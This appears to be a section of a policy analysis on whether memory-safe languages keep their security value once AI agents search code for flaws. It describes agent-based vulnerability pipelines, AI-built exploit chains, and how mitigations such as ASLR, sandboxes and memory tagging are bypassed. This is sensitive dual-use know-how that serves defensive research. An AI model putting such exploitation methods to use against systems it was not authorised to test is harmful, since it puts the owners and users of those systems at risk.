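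The estimate also leaves out memory errors that intruders use after they get in. A quarter of the flaws in the catalogue require existing access to the machine, and attackers typically use these to gain more privileges. Removing them might stop an intrusion partway through, although an intruder with an administrator's stolen password wouldn't need such a flaw.

### What migration costs

CISA and its partner agencies argue that safer products would save money on patching and incident response, which would defray "some of the upfront cost". This is a weaker claim than that migration pays for itself. No company seems to have published a full account of what a migration cost and saved, so the cost has to be pieced together.

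Training has at least one useful figure. In a survey that Google published in 2023, more than two thirds of its developers who had learned Rust said they felt confident contributing to Rust code within two months. If a team of 50 lost half its working time for those two months, the cost would be:

50 × 2 × 0.5 = 50 person-months

That is about 8 per cent of the team's work for a year, and the company spends it only once. Experienced people are harder to budget for. The US agencies advise employers to name memory-safe languages in job requirements, partly to signal demand to universities, according to ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* (2025). That suggests a shortage, but the advice doesn't include an estimate of how much more a Rust programmer costs.

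A company that mixes Rust and C++ also has to maintain two sets of tools and the interfaces between them. The closest public figure for this cost is Google's $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation, but that money went into tools for everyone, so it is a poor guide to what one company would spend.

Whether the code is new makes the largest difference. Suppose that a component takes 10,000 hours to write in C++ and 12,000 in Rust, counting training and interfaces. A company that needs the component anyway pays 2,000 extra hours for Rust, whereas rewriting an existing component of that size costs all 12,000. Combined with the roughly sevenfold advantage per line that Google's numbers give new code over five-year-old code, that makes:

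12,000 ÷ 2,000 × 7 = 42

With these invented hours, each extra hour prevents 42 times as many flaws if the company spends it on new code. The gap would be wider if other companies also had the shorter reviews and rarer rollbacks that Google had with Rust, because these would reduce the 2,000 hours.

Certification makes it more expensive to replace code in aircraft, cars and industrial equipment. Makers of flight software generally follow a standard called DO-178C, which requires them to trace each requirement through to tested code. The corresponding standards are ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61508 for industry. A maker that rewrites its code has to produce much of that evidence again and also justify its trust in the compiler. Ferrous Systems, a Berlin company, has offered a Rust compiler approved for cars and industry since 2023, which makes the compiler requirement easier to meet.

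There seems to be no public figure for the cost of recertifying a rewritten component. The benefit against ordinary attackers looks modest, since industrial systems account for only 50 of the 1,612 flaws in CISA's catalogue. But a count of flaws doesn't reflect that an attack on a power station could do far more damage than one on a website.

### Rival uses of the same money

A hospital can't rewrite its VPN gateway in Rust, but it can require a second login factor, install fixes sooner or separate its networks. The table shows the maximum number of break-ins each measure could prevent if it worked perfectly, out of 100 that follow Verizon's proportions.

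| Measure | Break-ins it could prevent, out of 100 | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe code in every exploited product | About 10 | Software makers |
| Patching as soon as a flaw is public | About 24 | Customers, once the maker has a fix |
| Login that stolen credentials cannot defeat | 13, plus some of the 16 that begin with phishing | Customers and their suppliers |
| Network separation | Few, but it limits the damage from all of them | Customers |

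The figure of 24 for patching comes from the 31 break-ins that began with a vulnerability. Garrity found that attackers were already using 23 per cent of the flaws in VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities by the day the flaws were published, which leaves 31 × 0.77 ≈ 24. Aviatrix puts the share exploited before publication at only 3.8 per cent, but it uses the date CISA listed a flaw, which can be long after the first attack.

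Customers are nowhere near these limits and could still gain plenty from measures they already know how to carry out. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and that the median time to a complete fix had risen from 32 days to 43. Only 23 per cent of third-party suppliers with missing or weak multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts had fully corrected the problem.

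Patching and migration are more closely linked than the table suggests. Verizon blames the slower fixes on the growing number of flaws, and the median organisation had 50 per cent more critical flaws to patch than the year before. If software makers shipped fewer memory errors, their customers could patch the remaining flaws sooner.

Separating networks helps however the intruder got in. Charrier and colleagues recommend keeping firewalls and VPN gateways apart from critical systems such as domain controllers, the servers that manage a company's user accounts. Aviatrix especially emphasizes restricting network paths, including the outgoing connections that nearly every intruder needs. Aviatrix sells network security, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Google's general advice is much the same.

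Software makers have different alternatives to migration. Samsung could have left its image decoder in C++ and run it in a sandbox. Under Google's "Rule of 2", programmers should combine no more than two of three risks: untrusted input, an unsafe language and high privileges. Samsung's service had all three. A sandbox would probably have been cheaper than a rewrite, though spyware vendors do find additional flaws that let them escape sandboxes. Makers of network appliances may do better to spend first on proper checks on input and permissions. Charrier and colleagues found that missing checks were common in these products and that ordinary good practice could fix them.

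### Where the premise holds

Premise 2 is strongest for new code in phones, browsers and operating systems. Attackers are known to use memory errors there, a safe language adds little cost if the company has to write the code anyway, and the company can spread that cost over very many users. In the invented regret table, migration beat doing nothing by one unit if AI changed little, but the margin is probably wider for new phone code.

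It also holds for new network code that would otherwise be written in C or C++, such as the part of a gateway that reads incoming packets. VPN and network products account for 17 per cent of CISA's catalogue, nearly as much as Windows, although far fewer of them are in use. But the benefit is limited to that part of the product. The SonicWall exploit would have worked even if the appliance's packet reader had no flaws.

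Migration would bring almost no benefit for WordPress plugins and business applications in Java or Python. For an organisation that only buys software, stronger login and faster patching look like better uses of its budget, though it can still prefer suppliers with safer code.

It is doubtful that wholesale rewrites of old code pay off against ordinary crime and espionage, and most doubtful where the maker would have to certify the result again. A small, exposed component can be an exception if attackers keep targeting it. In September 2025, five months after fixing the flaw that LANDFALL used, Samsung patched another zero-day in the same image library.

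## What AI finds when it searches code for vulnerabilities

Moving code to a memory-safe language protects against AI attackers only to the extent that they would otherwise exploit memory errors. Premise 3, that the security gain persists when attackers use AI, therefore depends partly on which flaws AI finds, in what code and at what cost. Almost all the public evidence comes from defenders, who choose which software to search and aim to get its flaws fixed.

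### How an AI search works

The AI company Anthropic has described its method in some detail. In early 2026 Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off computing environment without internet access, and gave the model Claude Mythos Preview a short instruction that amounted to asking it to find a vulnerability. The model worked as an agent, meaning that it could run programs and act on the results as well as write text. The search had five steps:

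1. The model scores every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. A file that reads raw data from the internet or handles logins gets a 5.
2. Separate agents take one file each, starting with the highest scores. An agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for example that a function trusts a length stated in its input.
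3. The agent builds an input that should trigger the error and runs the program. If nothing happens, it can add logging or use a debugger, revise the hypothesis and try again.
4. A sanitizer reports whether the run caused a memory error.
5. Another agent reads the finished report and checks that the flaw is real and important. This removes flaws that would affect one user in a million.

Giving each agent its own file makes it less likely that hundreds of them will report the same bug. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, which the company ran on more than fifty of its own repositories. (Project Glasswing is the Anthropic programme that gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview.) Cloudflare found that a single agent could usefully cover perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository before it ran out of room for what it had read. It therefore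 runs about fifty agents at once, each looking for one kind of attack in one part of the code. A checking agent then tries to disprove each finding. For flaws in shared libraries, another agent works out whether an outsider's input can reach the faulty code, a stage Cloudflare considers the most important.

Memory errors suit this kind of search because the fourth step needs no human judgement. Writing past the end of a list is wrong in any program, so a sanitizer can report it without information about the program's purpose. An agent can use some computing time to test one hypothesis after another and discard the wrong ones. Anthropic used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find bugs in Mozilla's Firefox browser and reported 112 to Mozilla, all of which turned out to be real.

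Logic bugs are harder to confirm automatically. Suppose a payroll program lets a manager see salaries in another department. The program doesn't crash, and the code alone may not show whether the company wanted managers to have that access. Someone has to state the rule before an agent can test whether the program breaks it.

A sanitizer proves that an error exists, but not that the error is useful to an attacker. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had received 34 reports through Anthropic's free scanning service by early November. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's ledger of findings gives a true-positive rate of 94.2 per cent. Both sets of figures could be accurate if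 many of the rejected reports describe real bugs that don't threaten security, but overworked maintainers still have to read those reports.

### A crash in OpenBSD for under $20,000

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The code failed to check one end of a range of numbers sent by the other computer in a connection. An extreme value could cause an arithmetic overflow, after which the kernel tried to write through a null pointer and the machine crashed. An attacker could remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary internet connections.

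Carlini and colleagues ran their search on OpenBSD about a thousand times for a total of less than $20,000. The searches produced this flaw, which lets an attacker remotely crash a carefully written system, and several dozen less serious findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but they warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. The total is therefore the better measure of what the search cost, and an intelligence service or a spyware company could easily afford it.

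A memory-safe language might not have prevented that crash. Safe Rust has no null pointers, so the programmer would have had to decide what to do when the list was empty. A programmer who believed the list could never be empty might have written code that panics in that case, and a panic in a kernel can also bring down the machine.

The case for a bounds check is clearer in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in its decoder for the common H.264 format. The decoder numbers the pieces of each frame and reserves one number to mean "no piece". In a frame with an abnormally large number of pieces, a real piece could get the reserved number, and the decoder would then write outside its buffer. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it since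 then, although FFmpeg is one of the most heavily tested programs in the world. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, because an attacker could write only a few bytes and would probably struggle to exploit it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several other important flaws.

The age of these flaws matters for Google's policy of leaving most old code alone, which assumes that flaws disappear steadily as people find them. With the average lifetime of 4.1 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, the share of flaws remaining would be:

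after 10 years: e^(−10/4.1) ≈ 8.7 per cent

after 20 years: e^(−20/4.1) ≈ 0.8 per cent

after 27 years: e^(−27/4.1) ≈ 0.1 per cent

Under this model, large programs will still contain a few very old flaws, so finding one in OpenBSD and one in FFmpeg doesn't refute it. But Carlini and colleagues say that many of the flaws they found were ten or twenty years old. If 20-year-old flaws are nearly as common as 10-year-old ones in code of the same original quality, old code is more dangerous than the model implies. Testing this would require the age of every flaw the agents found and the amount of code of each age they searched.

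Anthropic said in April that it had found thousands more high-severity and critical flaws, but it could not describe them because over 99 per cent of its finds were still unpatched. The best evidence for the claim is a check of 198 reports, in which security contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases and came within one level of it in 98 per cent. This supports the model's ratings for similar flaws, though curl's maintainers have since judged the reports they received much more harshly.

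Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By October the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them.

The gain was even greater in turning flaws into attacks. In one of Anthropic's tests, Carlini and colleagues ran models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each run could cause. Opus 4.6 reached the middle grade once and no higher. The newer model, Mythos Preview, took complete control of the program's execution in ten fully patched targets.

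### Firefox's 271 bugs

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox in a typical month of 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 of them, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

| Mozilla's rating | What it means | Bugs found by Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| High | Normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw | 180 |
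| Moderate | Would be high, but the victim has to do something unusual and complicated | 80 |
| Low | Annoying but far from harmful, such as a safe crash | 11 |

Outsiders reported another 41 of the April bugs. Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older methods such as fuzzing. AI therefore found at least:

271 + ⅔ × 111 = 345 of 423, or about 82 per cent

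Some of the increase came from human effort. Mozilla built its search system on top of its existing fuzzing equipment, and more than 100 people contributed code to the campaign. The increase also began before Mythos Preview arrived. Fixes rose to 60 or 70 a month in February and March, when Mozilla was using publicly available models.

Most of the 180 high-rated bugs would be only one part of an exploit chain, not enough on their own to take over a computer. Mozilla generally rates bugs without building exploits for them. It rates a bug as high if the sanitizer reports a predictable symptom, such as a use after free, and assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort. This method treats memory errors as serious by default, which is sensible for deciding what to fix but less useful for measuring what attackers could do.

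Mozilla has not published a breakdown of the 271 bugs by type, but it released short descriptions of 12 reports from the campaign, chosen somewhat arbitrarily. Five describe code using memory after freeing it, including one bug that had been in the code for 20 years, and one describes a read past the end of a buffer. Two more involve tricking the browser into treating ordinary data as an object, which can also lead to memory corruption. Safe Rust would have prevented at least half of the errors in this small sample.

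In November, after the April campaign, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had identified another 81 previously undisclosed Firefox vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some may be in code added since the spring. Others may be old flaws that only a stronger model could find, in which case defenders can't rely on a single AI search, however thorough.

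### Safe and unsafe languages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which uses several programming languages, consistently saw more false positives from the models in projects written in memory-unsafe languages. An agent can suspect a memory error in almost any pointer or array access in C, while safe Rust already rules out most of those errors.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's report of no false positives among memory errors in FFmpeg, but the two companies were probably counting at different stages. Cloudflare set its agents to over-report and filtered the results later, while Anthropic counted only findings that a sanitizer had confirmed. Wrong guesses about C code are common, but a sanitizer makes them easy to reject.

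Cloudflare didn't publish the number of real flaws it found in each language, so its experience doesn't show how much safer its Rust code is. Fewer false positives may even give attackers a small advantage when they search Rust code, because they waste less time on false leads, but this helps them little if there are hardly any memory errors to find. Some memory errors do remain in unsafe code. For example, Carlini and colleagues report an out-of-bounds write in a virtual machine monitor (the software that keeps cloud customers' machines apart) written in a memory-safe language. Mythos Preview found the flaw but could not turn it into a working exploit.

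Cloudflare says that other leading models found a fair number of the bugs that Mythos Preview found, but usually failed to combine them into a working attack.

### More memory errors, fewer injection flaws

*Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026), from the security firm Securin, compares the types of flaw among 186 publicly credited to AI with those among all 40,323 CVEs published in 2026 up to the time of the study. It also looks separately at 1,654 of those CVEs that Verma calls "weaponized", meaning that someone has published code to exploit the flaw, not necessarily that anyone has used it in an attack.

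Verma's article gives two different sets of percentages without explaining why. The table shows both, together with Aviatrix's figures for CISA's catalogue.

| Group of flaws | Memory errors | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Credited to AI (Verma) | 50.1% or 57.7% | 4.2% or 3.8% |
| With a public exploit, 2026 (Verma) | 9.8% or 9.5% | 31.0% or 24.3% |
| All published in 2026 (Verma) | 18.4% or 19.0% | 23.0% or 20.1% |
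| In CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws (Aviatrix) | 30.7% | 22.0% |

Whichever set of figures is right, memory errors are about three times as common among the flaws AI finds as among all flaws, and injection flaws are much rarer. The article's claim that memory errors are six times as common among AI's finds as among weaponized flaws is weaker. The second set of figures supports it (57.7 ÷ 9.5 ≈ 6.1), but the first gives about 5. More importantly, public exploits are a poor measure of attacks. Exploits for web applications are often short and easy to publish, while companies that sell phone spyware keep theirs secret. Memory errors are less than twice as common among AI's finds as among flaws that attackers have used.

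Verma also says that AI-found flaws are five times as likely as others to have a public exploit, but his counts, 29 of 185 against 1,654 of 40,323, give a ratio of 3.8. (The sample is 186 in one place and 185 in another.) Securin's separate list of exploited flaws includes four of the 185, or 2.2 per cent, against 0.5 per cent of all CVEs. With only four cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 5.5 per cent, so attackers may favour these flaws strongly or hardly at all.

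Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published at the end of September, makes a larger comparison but sorts flaws by their effect. Half of the flaws Google identified as likely AI finds allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own code on someone else's machine, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws, according to Markovic (2026) in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. Google rated 58 per cent of the likely AI finds as medium risk and 39 per cent as low risk, compared with 28 and 69 per cent of other flaws, according to Mascellino (2026) in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*.

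Google's 50 per cent figure is for flaws that allow remote code execution, which include command injection flaws as well as many memory errors, so it should not be read as the share of memory errors. Google's main example is a command injection flaw that an AI research agent called Hacktron found in BeyondTrust's remote-support products. Attackers were using it within four days of its publication.

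### How far the choice of target explains the mix

The high share of memory errors may reflect where researchers pointed the models. Carlini and colleagues openly concentrated on memory errors, and list four reasons in rough order of priority:

- Operating systems, browsers and other critical programs are written in C and C++.
- People have audited these programs so often that the remaining flaws are hard to find, which makes them a good test of a model.
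- Sanitizers make memory errors easy to confirm.
- The researchers had long experience of exploiting memory errors and could check the results efficiently.

Of these explanations, only the ease of confirming memory errors suggests that AI search is better suited to them than to other flaws. The others concern the software and the people involved. Google similarly thinks its own result largely reflects researchers' habit of sending AI agents to audit infrastructure and sensitive privilege boundaries.

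A simple calculation shows how much the choice of target could explain. Suppose that a model finds every kind of flaw equally well, that 80 per cent of its finds are in C and C++ programs, and that 70 per cent of the flaws in those programs are memory errors. If the other programs have none, the share of memory errors among all its finds is:

0.80 × 0.70 = 56 per cent

That falls between Verma's two figures, so a model that isn't especially good at finding memory errors could have produced his result. The 80 per cent is invented, but it is plausible for a sample drawn largely from operating systems, browsers and network software.

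Even a balanced choice of targets would probably leave some bias towards memory errors. An agent that can confirm one kind of flaw automatically will finish more reports of that kind. Cloudflare noticed that models drift towards types of attack that have already worked, and added a stage that sends agents back to areas they had neglected. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would give the same model equal time on C++ and Java programs containing known numbers of each type of flaw.

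Attackers may not choose the same targets as researchers. Spyware companies would presumably use AI on phones and browsers, and ransomware gangs on office gateways and web applications, where the usual flaws are different. The mix of flaws in these studies is therefore a poor guide to the mix in future attacks. But the studies do show that anyone with a strong model and a moderate budget can find memory errors in heavily tested C and C++ code, and a memory-safe replacement would remove those errors.

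### How many of AI's finds attackers use

So far, attackers have exploited few of the flaws that researchers found with AI. Garrity combined a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative with his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic, and checked them against VulnCheck's record of exploited flaws. By mid-2026, attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-attributed flaws, or 1.3 per cent. Garrity puts the rate for all flaws at 1.4 per cent and concludes that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited. He calls the effect of AI discovery real but modest, and says it has been overhyped.

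The two rates don't measure quite the same thing. Garrity's 1.4 per cent divides all 495 flaws newly listed as exploited in the first half of the year, including some that were many years old, by the number of CVEs published in the same months. That implies about 35,000 new CVEs. A closer comparison would count only flaws that were both published and exploited in those six months. His breakdown by age suggests that there were between about 190 and 350:

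190 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 0.5 per cent

350 ÷ 35,000 = 1.0 per cent

If most of the AI-attributed flaws were also new, attackers used them somewhat more often than other flaws. But with only 14 cases, the true rate could be from 0.7 to 2.2 per cent, so there may be no difference. Any difference could also arise because attackers and AI researchers both tend to target widely used software.

Garrity names the 11 products affected by those 14 flaws. Windows, the Linux kernel and the file server ProFTPD are mostly written in C or C++. But GeoServer and Apache ActiveMQ are written in Java, the publishing system Ghost is written in JavaScript, and the BeyondTrust flaw was the command injection that Hacktron found. Memory errors may therefore make up most of the flaws AI finds, but not most of the subset that attackers use.

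The timing also limits what the count can show. Project Glasswing began in April, and similar programmes from Microsoft and OpenAI followed in May, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs, but the threat level has not changed* (2026). Attackers often take months or years to use a published flaw, and they had barely had time to use many of the 1,061.

Later figures show the same pattern, though they cover fewer AI-found flaws. By 9 November VulnCheck had traced the discovery of 442 CVEs to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them (0.45 per cent). That is again too few to show that these flaws are less likely than average to be exploited.

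Meanwhile, the total number of published flaws has risen sharply. Epoch AI, a research group, counts high-severity and critical CVEs from 21 large organisations such as Microsoft, Google and the Linux project. Its count for June was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks AI almost certainly made flaws easier to find, but warns that greater interest in looking for them may explain part of the increase. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted about 48,000 in the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI.

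Published flaws rose by 105 per cent in a year, but additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose by 37 per cent, according to figures from Cisco's threat researchers reported in Hinton (2026), *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Microsoft's October update covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had already used one of them. The researchers expect the surge in new reports to level off once AI has worked through the old code.

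A smaller share can still mean more attacks. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average therefore rose by about two thirds:

127 ÷ 12 ≈ 10.6 a month in 2025

141 ÷ 8 ≈ 17.6 a month in 2026

Google attributes the growth mainly to flaws that makers had already disclosed and patched (Greig, 2026). It thinks attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the patch fixed. If so, every fix for an old memory error helps attackers target customers who haven't installed it yet. New code without the error avoids this risk because it doesn't need the fix.

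All these counts include only disclosed flaws, so they omit any that a spy agency finds with AI and keeps secret. They also miss many disclosed flaws that AI found, because CVE records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix such flaws without requesting a CVE number. Townsend (2026) reports in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* that the security firm Rapid7 saw AI in only 8 per cent of the incidents it tracked from July to September. The real share could be higher, because investigators can recognise AI only when it leaves traces.

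In May, Google reported what SiliconANGLE (2026) calls the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. The flaw let an attacker bypass two-factor login in a web-based administration tool. It was not a memory error, and the tool's maker has since patched it. Google concluded that a model had assisted partly because the exploit code contained textbook formatting and an invented severity score. The criminals planned to attack many targets at once, but their own mistakes probably got in the way.

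## Removing a class of bugs compared with making attacks harder

Many defences for C and C++ programs make memory errors harder to exploit without removing them. Engineers designed those defences against people, who have limited time and patience, but an AI agent can repeat a search thousands of times. Premise 3, that memory-safe code keeps its benefit against attackers who use AI, therefore depends on how the code keeps attackers out.

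A hard barrier makes an attack step impossible, while friction only makes it slower or more tedious. The bounds check in safe Rust is a hard barrier, because no input will make the program write past the end of a list. Selling a program without its source code is friction, since an attacker can still work out what the program does from its machine instructions. That used to take skilled people a long time. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from such programs, and the model then found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems.

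They warn that defences that rely mainly on friction may become considerably weaker, because models run at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to remain important, such as W^X, which lets a program write to a piece of memory or run instructions from it, but not both, and KASLR, which randomises the kernel's location in memory.

W^X does rule out one step, writing new instructions into memory and running them, but attackers can still string together fragments of code already there, as Mythos Preview did in its FreeBSD attack. KASLR fits the definition less well, because a second flaw that reveals the kernel's location defeats it. Carlini and colleagues describe such bypasses themselves, including one in which the Linux kernel reveals an address by design. KASLR seems better described as raising the number of flaws an attack needs.

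### What cheap search finds

A simple model shows why the difference matters more when searching is cheap:

expected finds = flaws per million lines × millions of lines × share of flaws found

chance of at least one find = 1 − e^(−expected finds)

The second formula is the usual one for independent events. If an attacker finds three flaws on average, the chance of finding none is e^(−3), or 5 per cent. The table applies both formulas to a million lines of code, using Google's flaw densities for Android. Its last row uses the least favourable estimate for Rust, which allows for luck and for flaws that nobody has found yet.

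| Code | Flaws per million lines | Expected finds if the attacker finds 1% | Chance of at least one | Chance if the attacker finds every flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C or C++ | 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| C or C++ with 70% of flaws removed | 300 | 3 | 95% | almost 100% |
| Rust | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Rust, least favourable estimate | 2.8 | 0.028 | 2.8% | 94% |

Removing 70 per cent of the flaws in C code, which would be a major achievement for a security team, lowers an attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw only from near certainty to 95 per cent. If finds rise in proportion to effort, getting back to the original ten finds takes 10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 times as much searching. At the price of the OpenBSD search, that is about $67,000 instead of $20,000, a difference that would matter little to an intelligence service.

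Extra money doesn't help an attacker in the same way against Rust code with 0.2 flaws per million lines, because even a search that found every flaw would turn up only one per five million lines on average. So premise 3 holds comfortably if Google's count is about right. On the least favourable estimate, it holds only while searches stay incomplete, because an attacker who could find every flaw would probably find at least one.

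In the same model, if a product has a million lines of Rust but still has 100,000 lines of C, a search that finds 1 per cent of flaws finds an average of one flaw in the C and has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one.

### Where the model breaks down

The density assumed for C and C++ may well be too high. At 100 flaws per million lines, a search that finds 1 per cent of the flaws in a million lines would find one on average. Removing 70 per cent of the flaws would then lower the attacker's chance of finding at least one from 63 to 26 per cent, which is a worthwhile reduction. Partial measures do little only when there are many more flaws than the attacker needs.

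Not every find becomes an attack, either. Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, had publicly available models work from fixes that Linux developers had already published. The models tried to trigger 152 of the corresponding flaws from an ordinary app on an Android system. They managed it for 38, and turned 17 of those into exploits that took control of the kernel. If the same 11 per cent (17 ÷ 152) of finds were usable here, the first two rows of the table would give:

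10 × 0.11 = 1.1 usable finds, a 67 per cent chance of at least one

3 × 0.11 = 0.33 usable finds, a 28 per cent chance

The researchers had already screened out flaws that an app couldn't reach, so the usable share of all flaws found would be even lower. But an attacker can make up for this by searching more. Finding 10 per cent of the flaws instead of 1 per cent brings the second figure back up to about 96 per cent.

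Exploit chains change the result in the other direction. Suppose an attack needs any two flaws. An attacker who finds ten on average will still almost always find at least two, and one who finds three on average will do so 80 per cent of the time. In the Rust code, the chance drops to about two in a million.

The model assumes that the attacker finds the same share of flaws in both languages, which may overstate Rust's advantage. Rust's remaining memory errors should mostly be in unsafe code, so an attacker can search for the `unsafe` keyword and look there first. If this raised the share found from 1 to 10 per cent, the chance of finding a flaw in a million lines of Rust would rise from 0.2 to 2 per cent.

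The model also doesn't account for defenders who search for bugs at the same time. In a comment on LWN in March 2026, wtarreau, who handles reports on the Linux kernel's security list, wrote that reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years, and that most of the recent ones were correct. The list was also receiving duplicates every day from people who had found the same bug with different tools, which had never happened before. If attackers' AI models tend to find the same flaws as defenders' AI models, each fix removes a bug that an attacker would probably have found, and C code gets safer faster than the model implies. wtarreau suspects that people are reporting bugs faster than programmers write them.

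### Randomised addresses

ASLR is the equivalent of KASLR for ordinary programs. The main operating systems use it by default, and it slows programs only slightly. However, FreeBSD does not randomise the location of its kernel.

Randomisation seems to protect better against AI attackers who start outside the machine than against those who already have an account on it. Mythos Preview found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel that allowed out-of-bounds writes, including many that an outsider could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, it had not exploited any of them remotely, which Carlini and colleagues credit to the kernel's layers of defence. But starting from an ordinary user's account, it took full control of the machine nearly a dozen times by combining two, three or sometimes four flaws. A program already on the machine can make many more kinds of request to the kernel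 than an outsider can over a network, so it probably has more ways to find a leaked address.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks with defences off and on, using 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and Chrome's V8 JavaScript engine. For each flaw, a model received an input that triggered it and had two hours to turn that input into a working attack. With the defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. Turning on standard defences, such as ASLR and stack canaries, reduced success substantially but not to zero. These results date from May 2026, and later models are stronger.

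*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview broke into 69 more targets without using the flaw the researchers had chosen. Fixing that flaw would not have protected those programs. They match the top rows of the table, where removing one flaw makes no difference.

Shehada and Qian left Android's production defences on, including KASLR and checks on where the kernel may jump to. A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321. They adapted some of the exploits to real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, where 12 of 14 trials succeeded. They capped spending on each flaw, so the 21 failures don't show that the defences would have stopped an attacker with a larger budget.

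Friction can still be useful if it delays an attack until the fix arrives, but in this study the delay would have had to be very long. For the eight combinations of flaw and phone that Google patched during the study, the fix reached the phone a median of 181 days after Linux developers published it. Defences that made the agents ten times slower would have delayed the median exploit by about six days.

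### Sandboxes

V8 has its own internal sandbox, which replaces most direct memory addresses with positions in a table so that a corrupted object can't simply point anywhere in memory. *ExploitBench* (2026), by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, tested models on 41 known V8 flaws with this sandbox switched on. Public models routinely triggered the flaws but did not reliably escape the sandbox. Cheng and colleagues report that, in the same test, Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing on 21 of the 41 and that no other model did so on the standard set-up. Even then, an attacker would control only one browser tab and would have to escape another sandbox to reach the rest of the computer.

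In one case, Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked nearly every time for a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Lee and the author of an earlier exploit had once discussed the same plan and dismissed it as too complex. This is how Carlini and colleagues feared that defenses that only make attacks harder would fail.

Adding layers of protection doesn't necessarily help if each one only makes an attack harder. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, asked GPT-5.2 to write a file through QuickJS, another JavaScript engine, with seven protections active. These included ASLR, hardware protection of return addresses and a sandbox that blocked the launch of other programs. The model succeeded by chaining seven function calls in code that runs as a program exits. The blog post that LWN covered concludes more generally from such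 results that a stack of sandboxes is, to an agent, "an iterated version of the same problem".

Firefox provides a counterexample. Researchers had several times escaped its sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour, in the browser's privileged process. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default so that nobody could alter them, rather than fixing each case separately. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI searches, they found many attempts at this kind of escape, all blocked by the change. Models did find other ways out, including a gap in the sandbox Firefox uses for third-party libraries. The freeze has nothing to do with memory errors, but it is good evidence for the broader claim, because it removed one class of flaw and withstood repeated AI attempts, while models kept finding new escapes from individual sandboxes.

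### Memory tagging

Memory tagging adds a check in the processor. The chip designer Arm published its version, MTE, in 2019. Each allocated block of memory gets one of 16 tags, and a pointer to the block carries the same tag. If the tags differ when the program uses the pointer, the processor reports an error.

Neighbouring blocks get different tags, so an overflow that runs from one block into the next always causes a mismatch. A write that lands far away, or a dangling pointer to memory that now has a new random tag, may match by luck about one time in 16. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

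1 − (15/16)^n

Memory tagging is a hard barrier against simple overflows but a weaker one against other memory errors, where an attacker has about a 51 per cent chance of succeeding within 11 attempts. An attacker can keep trying if the program restarts after every crash and nobody reads the logs, but someone attacking a journalist's phone may get only one attempt.

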